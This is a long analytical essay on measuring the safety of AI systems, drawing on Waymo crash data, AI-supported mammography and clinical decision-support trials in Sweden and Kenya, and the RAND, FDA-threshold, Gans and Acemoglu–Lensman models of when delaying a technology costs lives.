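Waymo's figures are newer and cover more than five times the distance. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had travelled 271.3 million miles on surface streets, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction of 82.1%, or 841 crashes, implies that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance and that Waymo's cars had about 183. The reported 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer, implies about 58 expected and three observed.

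Both rates are more than double those of Teoh and colleagues, who found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo includes less serious injuries, raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to human driving in the parts of each city where its own cars drive. For San Francisco, these adjustments help produce a human rate of 6.71, compared with 1.27 in the institute's study. A reader who distrusts the adjustments can still rely on the overall result, because the two methods give nearly the same reduction, 82% and 81%. Empty cars are also unlikely to explain the reduction, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage figures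 that Waymo supplied.

### Deaths and fault

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of the records, lists three through August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, for which Waymo blamed a human driver, according to NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then struck him. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

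Two of these crashes fall within the 271 million miles. The human drivers in the institute's study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is roughly twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash instead of every death. At the study's rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet that was no safer than people would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Waymo also says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

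Federal crash reports do not assign fault, so outsiders have to judge it from the descriptions, most of which the companies write. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Fault seemed mixed or unclear in only four, including one in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

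Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than they ran into the back of human-driven vehicles. The difference could be chance, but it does not suggest that Waymos brake in ways that surprise people, despite the number of rear-end crashes. Still, most of the errors that Understanding AI found came from stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing mistake took a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people reported back pain. Waymo's comparison omits this crash because it excludes freeways and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion matches the way police records count vehicles, but it could hide real harm if robotaxis often cause collisions between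 other vehicles.

### Old miles and new software

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles driven years ago may be weak evidence about today's cars. Waymo's total does combine all versions, but an older edition of its safety page gives the figures to December 2025. Subtracting those from the newer figures gives rough numbers for the first half of 2026. In those six months, the cars drove about 100 million miles and had about 61 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the roughly 358 that human drivers would have had. The subtraction is imprecise because Atlanta appears only in the newer figures, but the recent cars seem to be at least as safe as the earlier ones.

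A fleet of this size can reveal a very bad update quickly. It has two or three injury crashes a week, compared with about 14 at the human rate, so software that was only as good as an average driver would stand out within a week or so. But an update that made injury crashes 50% more common would take about three months to detect reliably, by which time the company might well have replaced it. Deaths will never provide timely evidence about individual versions, since even at the human rate the fleet would be in only two or three fatal crashes every six months.

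Total crash rates can also miss a specific fault. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal inquiry, begun in November 2026, into whether a Waymo update had kept its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo had reported no collisions, so the problem would hardly affect an injury rate, yet a child might easily have been crossing. California's order about freeways also followed incidents without injuries.

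### Tesla's figures

Tesla also publishes safety figures, but they don't show how often its software would crash without a person supervising it. In November 2025, Tesla reported on the safety page for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system that drivers using the system went about 5 million miles between major collisions, against about 700,000 for the average American driver. Drivers using the system have to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. They also choose when to switch it on, and may avoid doing so where crashes are most likely.

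Outsiders have much less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. According to Understanding AI, the company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts nearly everything important from its federal reports, including the description of what happened. Nobody outside the company could therefore repeat the institute's filtering or judge fault. A period without injury crashes also means little unless the distance driven is known. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3 / F rule a fleet would need about 0.9 million injury-free miles to show that it was no worse than they are. Robotaxi companies other than Waymo have published little or no mileage data.

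None of this shows that Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous. But as long as disclosure is voluntary, companies with good safety records have the most reason to publish them, so it would be a mistake to treat Waymo's results as evidence about robotaxis in general.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medicine has a better method for systems that can be tested on one group and withheld from another. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system first scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with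 the highest scores.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many are cancers that the screening missed. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, which was 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that the AI system reduced interval cancers. It did show non-inferiority, because even 18% more was within the allowed margin of 20% more.

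Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with the AI system and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, and another 82 were found later. In the other group, screening found 262, and another 93 were found later. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and only a little from the 11 fewer found later. Some of the 76 were probably dangerous cancers caught early, but others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A few more years of follow-up should help to distinguish between them. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die when the AI system is used.

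Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so any difference between them comes from the method of reading or from chance. Fleet data lack this protection because Waymo chooses where its cars go. Researchers can adjust for the city and the type of road, but not for the hour or the weather, because they lack figures for human mileage under those conditions. Randomisation does not solve the problem of small numbers, and even with over 100,000 women, the trial did not establish whether interval cancers had gone down. It also tested one AI system as Swedish radiologists used it, and a later version might perform differently.

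A ride-hailing app could run a similar trial by randomly sending either a robotaxi or a human driver to passengers who accept both. At Waymo's reported rates, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with robotaxis, which is enough to detect the difference. If the average trip is five miles, that takes a million rides in each group, and Waymo already provides more than half a million a week. Random assignment would settle most arguments about whether the difference comes from where and when the cars drive, at least for injuries.

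### What is missing for chatbots

Researchers can divide robotaxi crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers, but for chatbots they have no reliable count of harms, no count of comparable uses and usually no comparison group. If someone follows bad medical advice or becomes more isolated, no police report records it, and the harm may appear months later and have several other causes. The cases that reach the courts or the news show that serious harm can happen, but not how often. A company can count its own conversations, but nobody counts the times people ask a friend or a search engine the same thing. And people who confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier or more ill than those who don't.

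Developers have begun to publish how often worrying conversations occur, which is a real advance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. But OpenAI counted people in distress, whom the chatbot may have helped, harmed or not affected, and Sharma and colleagues could not see what users did afterwards. Neither study shows what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

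Experiments can compare people who use a system with people who don't. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the study can't show that use made them lonelier. It also had no group without a chatbot. Bean and colleagues included such a group in their study of medical advice, but the participants worked through invented cases, so the advice couldn't harm anyone.

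A study at 15 clinics in Nairobi is perhaps the closest equivalent to the Swedish trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool checking their decisions, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. It tested a tool for trained staff, who could ignore bad advice, rather than a chatbot that the public uses alone.

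A developer could do something similar for the public by choosing at random who gets a new feature first and, with their permission, following both groups through surveys or health records. Detecting rare harms would require very large groups. If a serious harm normally happens to one person in 100,000 each year and the feature doubles that rate, a year-long trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only a company that had already released its chatbot to the public could find that many people.

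## Counting the harm done by waiting

Evidence of this kind takes years to collect, and in the meantime people keep dying from ordinary crashes and diseases. Anyone who wants to hold a system back has to count those deaths too. Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars, argues in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* that people normally have to justify taking a risk, and here they also have to justify caution.

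Templeton imagines early cars that are 80 times as deadly as human drivers and kill 100 people in their first 100 million miles. If a mature version later drives a trillion miles a year, it will kill 2,000 people annually, whereas human drivers would have killed 12,500. Each year of delay in reaching the mature version therefore means 10,500 more deaths, far more than the 100 early ones. He grants that if the cars never become safer than people, the early deaths achieve nothing. The argument also holds only if releasing the cars early makes the mature fleet arrive sooner. RAND made the best-known attempt to test that idea with numbers in 2017.

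### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that compares road deaths, year by year, in a future with automated vehicles and a future without them. The user has to supply the assumptions:

- how much people will drive, and whether automated vehicles will make them travel more
- how safe ordinary cars will become
- when automated vehicles arrive, how fast they spread and how far
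- how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether their makers can upgrade the ones already on the road

The model doesn't predict any of these things. It only works out how many people would die if they were true.

The two researchers then used the model to compare three policies across 500 scenarios. The policies allowed automated vehicles to go on general sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions over about 15 years, and in all conditions over about 30. In many cases the difference was more than half a million lives. The agreement among scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 500 share the structure of a single model.

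RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the scenarios in detail. In one, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers trust them more, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

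### Where the half-million lives come from

A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Suppose that without automated cars, traffic would kill 40,000 Americans every year, and that the cars' share of all miles grows in a straight line. Then, for any year,

deaths prevented = 40,000 × share of miles × reduction in risk.

In 2030, under early release, the cars have 20% of the miles and are 63% safer than people, so they prevent about 5,100 deaths. Adding up the years to 2070 gives 840,000 for early release and 432,000 for late release. RAND's totals are higher because it expected Americans to drive more. The same arithmetic shows how much depends on each assumption:

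| Assumptions | Deaths prevented by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years | 432,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer, reaching 80% of miles in 10 years | 720,000 |
| Release in 2025 at 90% safer, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years | 864,000 |
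| Release in 2020, a ban from 2025 to 2045, then a fresh start at 90% safer | 303,000 |

Early release saves 840,000 lives, but only 57,000 of them before 2035, while the cars are still maturing. By 2040, when the cars go on sale under late release, early release has prevented 120,000 deaths. The other 288,000 deaths in the gap between the two scenarios all come after 2040, when the cars are equally safe in both and early release saves more lives only because more people already have them.

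The harm done by waiting depends heavily on how fast a late product would catch up. If the cars of 2040 took ten years to reach 80% of miles, the gap would shrink from 408,000 lives to 120,000. Templeton thinks catching up is possible but unlikely, though he notes that smartphones spread much faster than televisions did. Ten years is probably too fast for cars that people buy, since they keep them for so long. Robotaxis might spread that fast, because people can start using them without replacing a car.

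Early release also loses its advantage if the cars could have improved without it. A car that reached 90% by 2025 through private testing would save slightly more lives than one that went on sale in 2020 at 10%. But Groves said in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that near-perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment.

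RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. The connection is a reason to check the report's assumptions, which is fairly easy because the model is so simple.

### The risk of a backlash

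In 2017, Kalra repeated her warning that one crash could stop the industry. She concluded that the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that if the public was not ready for deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years".

A ban of that length, five years after release, would reduce the lives saved to about 303,000, fewer than if everyone had waited until 2040. Early release still saves more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a ban is above about 75%. A short delay is easier to defend. In this calculation, each year of delay reduces the lives saved by 2070 by about 29,000, while the ban reduces them by about 537,000. A year of extra testing would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance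 of the ban by more than about five percentage points. This is probably the best argument for Kalra's middle position, and it doesn't require anyone to value a death in a driverless car differently from any other.

So far, the public reaction to serious crashes has been narrower than Groves feared. Uber shut down its self-driving operations after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and Cruise closed in the aftermath of its 2023 accident. Neither crash stopped the technology as a whole, and Waymo kept expanding after both. But these are only two cases, and a crash caused by the largest company might have wider effects.

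### What happened instead

Neither of RAND's two futures has come about. In the early-release scenario, automated cars would cover 12% of American miles by 2026 if growth were linear, and about 0.75% even if it followed an S-shaped curve starting at 0.25%. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of the year, a pace equal to about 0.006% of the national total. Doubling that share to allow for other companies gives one mile in 8,000.

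Safety, however, has improved faster than in the scenario, in which the cars would be about 42% safer than people by now. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate. The Insurance Institute found a similar reduction after only 50 million driverless miles, which Americans drive in about eight minutes. Waymo had also driven at least 10 million miles by 2018, mostly with safety drivers.

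Waymo's record counts against the claim that self-driving cars need to be in wide use before they can become much safer than people. A small fleet in a few cities was enough, at least for those cities. The comparison isn't quite fair to RAND, because its scenarios concerned cars that anyone could buy and drive anywhere, and Waymo's troubles on freeways suggest that experience on one kind of road may not carry over to another. Since the fleet still drove on public roads, its record supports a limited release but doesn't show that Waymo could have made its cars as safe using only test tracks.

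The model is also hard to read as an account of lives lost, because a regulator's delay causes deaths only when there is something ready to release. American car makers certify their own vehicles, so no federal safety threshold was holding back a finished car in 2020. The wait since then has probably had more to do with the difficulty and cost of building the cars than with anyone's demand for perfection.

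### Two errors in approving drugs

Drug regulators have faced the same question for much longer, and they distinguish two errors: approving a drug that does not work or does more harm than good, and rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. When a bad drug injures someone, the patient, the doctor who prescribed it and the agency that approved it are all identifiable. The harm from delaying a good drug is harder to trace, because the people it would have saved die of their disease, which their death certificates list as the cause. Often nobody could identify these people even in principle, because no one knows which patients would have responded to the drug.

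Drug regulators have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to the harm it causes by acting, relative to the harm it allows by not acting, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

How strict should it be? By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. Making this chance smaller protects patients from useless drugs, but for a trial of a given size it also means that more effective drugs fail. If p is the share of candidate drugs that work, α the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails, the expected cost of the rule for each candidate is

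(1 − p) × α × (cost of approving a useless drug) + p × β × (cost of rejecting an effective one).

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that minimizes this kind of harm. They weighted the two errors using data on the death and disability each disease causes in the United States, and did the calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which they treat as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%, about eleven times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, so the standard threshold was too lenient. They conclude that the FDA is too conservative for some diseases and too aggressive for others.

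To see what these thresholds mean in practice, imagine 1,000 candidate drugs, half of which work, and trials large enough to catch 80% of the effective ones at the usual standard:

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 6 | 147 |
| 2.5% | 13 | 100 |
| 27.9% | 140 | 7 |

Moving from 2.5% to 27.9% lets through 93 more effective drugs and 127 more useless ones. That may well be a good exchange if the patients have a few months to live and nothing else to try.

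The lenient threshold looks much worse if most candidates fail. If only one in ten works, it adds about 19 effective drugs and 229 useless ones. Around 72% of all approved drugs then do nothing for the disease, and doctors can't tell which ones. An article on a BMJ blog called the proposal to relax the threshold for pancreatic cancer a bad idea, and there are good reasons to think so even if one cares only about the patients. A useless drug can still have side effects, and a patient who takes it may give up something better, such as chemotherapy, which gives many pancreatic cancer patients some extra months. Once a drug is on sale, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so a mistaken approval can take years to discover.

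The calculation still works despite these objections, because all of these harms should be counted as part of the harm of approving a useless drug. The objections do show that this harm is larger than the side effects alone, and that the right threshold depends on both how deadly the disease is and how many candidate drugs work. American regulators already accept weaker early evidence for some serious conditions through a process called accelerated approval.

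### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The best evidence on the harm done by withholding a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Penda has twice given an AI tool to about half of its clinicians and compared the results. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks clinicians' notes during each visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for moderate concerns. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

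In the 2025 study, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The reductions that Korom and colleagues found imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The 108 doctors who rated a sample of 5,666 visits did not know which group each visit came from. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes the rates uncertain, though it should affect both groups alike. Fewer than 40% of patients gave their own reports, which showed no clear difference between the groups. After eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

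OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but a test by people with less at stake was clearly desirable.

Unusually, the study also ran the software silently for clinicians without the tool, so the researchers could see the warnings those clinicians would have received. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the hidden tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. This is about as close as anyone can come to identifying a person killed by a delay, but it is weak evidence. Around 40% of that group's visits ended with a red alert in place, so almost any death would have had a fair chance of being among those visits. An infant also died in the group that had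 the tool. The tool had recommended oxygen, but its alerts did not appear reliably early in the rollout, and the clinician may never have seen them.

The people the tool helps can sometimes be identified too. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who found an infant's heart defect after the tool checked her work. She said on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. If Penda had not yet released the tool, nobody would have known that the delay had harmed the child.

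*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the more independent test, although three of its authors were from Penda. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome, treatment failure as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%).

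On those raw figures the tool did slightly worse. But the groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect. The written records improved, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate.

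The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4% of them to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. There were six deaths and 27 hospital admissions during the trial, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. Based on the 2025 study, delaying deployment by a year would have led to about 22,000 more visits with diagnostic errors and 29,000 more with treatment errors. Based on the 2026 trial, it would have led to about 2,000 more treatment failures, but the plausible range runs from 5,200 more to 400 fewer, so we can't be sure from this measure that the delay would have done any harm. The delay looks much worse when measured by errors because most patients got better either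 way, often from infections that would probably have cleared up on their own.

If the central estimate is right, withholding the tool from the control group during the trial led to comparatively few extra treatment failures, about 23. The trial tested an old model. A newer one might help patients more, but that would need its own evidence.

### When waiting has a real cost

The Penda results show why an estimate of the harm done by waiting is only as reliable as the evidence that the system helps. Waymo's injury record can support such an estimate for surface streets in the cities where it operates, but nobody yet knows how many injuries California's freeway order will cause or prevent.

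Waiting also does less harm if people can get much of the benefit from something safer, because only what the new system would add counts as a loss. AAA Foundation's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* describes a model of how driver-assistance features might spread through cars that people still drive. These features could prevent about 250,000 deaths over 30 years, or roughly a fifth of 40,000 a year, according to Streetsblog USA's *Advanced Vehicle Tech Could Help Prevent 250,000 Traffic Deaths Over 30 Years* (2023). If they did, replacing every human driver with a car 90% safer than today's drivers would save 28,000 lives a year instead of 36,000. Penda also had a simpler substitute. Before it used any language model, it built reminders for common conditions into its records system and ran other quality programmes. Within a year, the share of care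 that followed national guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to over 90%.

Finally, a system can prevent harm only if people use it. A forecast in *JAMA Surgery* estimated how many injuries driverless cars could prevent in the United States over a decade. If they cover 1% of miles and halve the risk, they could prevent about 67,000, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If they reach 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%, they could prevent more than a million. The second figure is about 15 times the first. The better safety record accounts for a factor of only 1.6, and greater use accounts for nearly all the rest. Armaan Malhotra, who led the work, told Howe in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* that the higher figure would require a "monumental effort".

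Surveys are a poor guide to whether people will make that effort. In early 2025, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one (Progressive Policy Institute, *Building Trust Through Transparency*, 2026), yet Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. Most Americans have never had the chance to ride in a self-driving car.

In the first month of the 2025 Penda study, clinicians who had the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors were 13% lower than in the other group. Postponing the release by a month would have done patients very little harm if Penda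 had spent that month improving the software and coaching the clinicians.

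## When learning is worth early harm

However, Penda might not have learned that clinicians were ignoring the alerts if it had never given them the tool. In the basic calculation, L is the later harm that people avoid because of such lessons. RAND's L was large because RAND assumed that cars would keep improving once they were on sale. Economists have since studied a more basic lesson, whether a new system does more harm than good. If people find out early that it does, they can stop using it.

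### The value of information

Suppose a system gives each user a benefit worth 1 a year. There is a 30% chance that it also does damage averaging 4 per user a year, which would leave the average user 3 worse off, and a 70% chance that it does no damage. Nobody knows which is true of the system.

Without more evidence, the expected result of a year's use is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so people do better without the system. If a perfect test could first show whether the system was safe, people would use it only if it was, and the expected result would be 0.7. The test is therefore worth up to 0.7 per user for each year of use. Economists call this gain the value of information, which is how much knowing something improves the results of people's decisions on average.

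Information that could not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense. If the damage were worth only 0.5, people would use the system whatever the test result. A developer who defends an early release as a way to learn should therefore be able to say which results would lead it to withdraw or change the product.

Learning through release differs from a perfect test in one important way, which is that people may get hurt while everyone finds out.

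### Gans's model

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubted that a pause would teach anyone much about the harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a planner who decides how widely people may use a new technology in each of two periods. The model has five quantities:

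- b, the benefit of full use for one period (no longer the baseline rate of harm)
- d, the damage from full use if the technology is harmful, which is greater than b
- m, the probability, before anyone has used it, that it is harmful
- x, the share of full use that the planner allows in the first period
- D, the discount factor, which is how much a gain in the second period counts compared with the same gain now

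If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x. Full use always reveals the harm, use by half the population reveals it half the time, and no use reveals nothing. A quiet first period is therefore good news, and the planner's estimate of the danger falls from m to

m(1 − x) / [m(1 − x) + 1 − m].

With m at 30% and x at one half, it falls to about 18%.

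If the planner could learn nothing, release would make sense only if the benefit, b, exceeded the expected damage, md, so m would have to be below b/d. With b = 1 and d = 4, this cut-off is 25%.

Now suppose that the planner can learn and can also withdraw the technology. Full release yields b − md in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if the technology is safe, which has probability 1 − m, and then gains b. The total is

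(b − md) + D(1 − m)b,

which is positive when m is below (1 + D)b / (d + Db), or 1.9 / 4.9, about 39%. At 30%, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. A planner who would reject the technology on its immediate merits should release it anyway, because finding out is worth more than it costs.

The 2024 draft prints this cut-off with a minus sign in the denominator, d − Db, which would raise it to 61%. That must be a misprint, because the draft's own expression for the total gives a loss of 0.55 when m is 50%. The error doesn't affect the general conclusion that learning about harms through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, repeats this conclusion.

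If nobody can reverse it, the users of the first period have to keep using the technology in the second, even if it turns out to be harmful. Learning then helps only the people who have not started yet. The expected total for a first-period share x is

(x + D)(b − md) + Dm(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is the value the planner would expect from releasing the technology to a share x of the population now and to everybody later, without learning anything. The second part is the value of learning. The technology is harmful with probability m, the planner finds this out with probability x, and the remaining 1 − x of the population then avoids a net loss of d − b. After a full release, 1 − x is zero, so learning has no value because nobody is left to protect.

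Full release at once is best only if holding back the last few users would cost more than it saves, which means that b − md must be at least Dm(d − b). This gives the lowest of the three cut-offs:

| What the planner can do | Full release makes sense if m is below | With b = 1, d = 4, D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing | b / d | 25% |
| Learn, and withdraw the technology | (1 + D)b / (d + Db) | 39% |
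| Learn, but not withdraw it from existing users | b / ((1 + D)d − Db) | 15% |

When m is above 15%, an irreversible technology should start with only part of the population. The best share is 69% when m is 20%, and 50% when m is 25%. At 28%, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse the technology, but one who can learn should still allow 42%. No release is worthwhile above about 29%. The draft puts this limit at 33% because its test is only whether an uneventful first period would justify continuing, not whether the whole plan produces a gain. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn therefore makes optimists more cautious, but it also leads some pessimists to allow a technology they would otherwise refuse.

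### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, signed the open letter that Gans was answering. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the best-developed economic case for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it was clear that students were learning less.

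As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. If m is now the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, m changes at the rate

−λm(1 − m).

In the numerical example, m starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, m falls to 8.4%, and after 40 it falls to 3.3%.

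A sector should switch when the gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, as in the example, this condition is

Q_new − Q_old > mλη × [Q_old / (ρ − g_old) + (δ − 1)Q_new / (ρ − g_new)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gets this year, where Q is its output with each technology. On the right, mλ is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the present value of everything a trapped sector would lose from then on. It loses the output of the old technology and suffers damage of δ times its new output, which that output only partly offsets. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at the rates g_old and g_new.

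Sectors differ in δ, which runs from 1 to 5. The least dangerous ones should switch first, since they have the least to lose. As m falls and the new technology pulls ahead, the condition comes to hold for more dangerous sectors too, so adoption is gradual. With the example's other values (a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology, and an even chance of being trapped), the formula gives these shares:

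| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Although the faster-growing technology is better, society should adopt it more slowly from some point after year 20, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. For a trapped sector, the present value of each unit of yearly damage beyond its output is 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, for the slower-growing technology and 1 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 500, for the faster-growing one. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the benefits when a technology grows quickly, because most of them lie far in the future.

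This result does not always hold. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The figure of 500 also comes from assuming that growth will stay just below the discount rate forever, which makes losses a century away weigh almost as much as losses today. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

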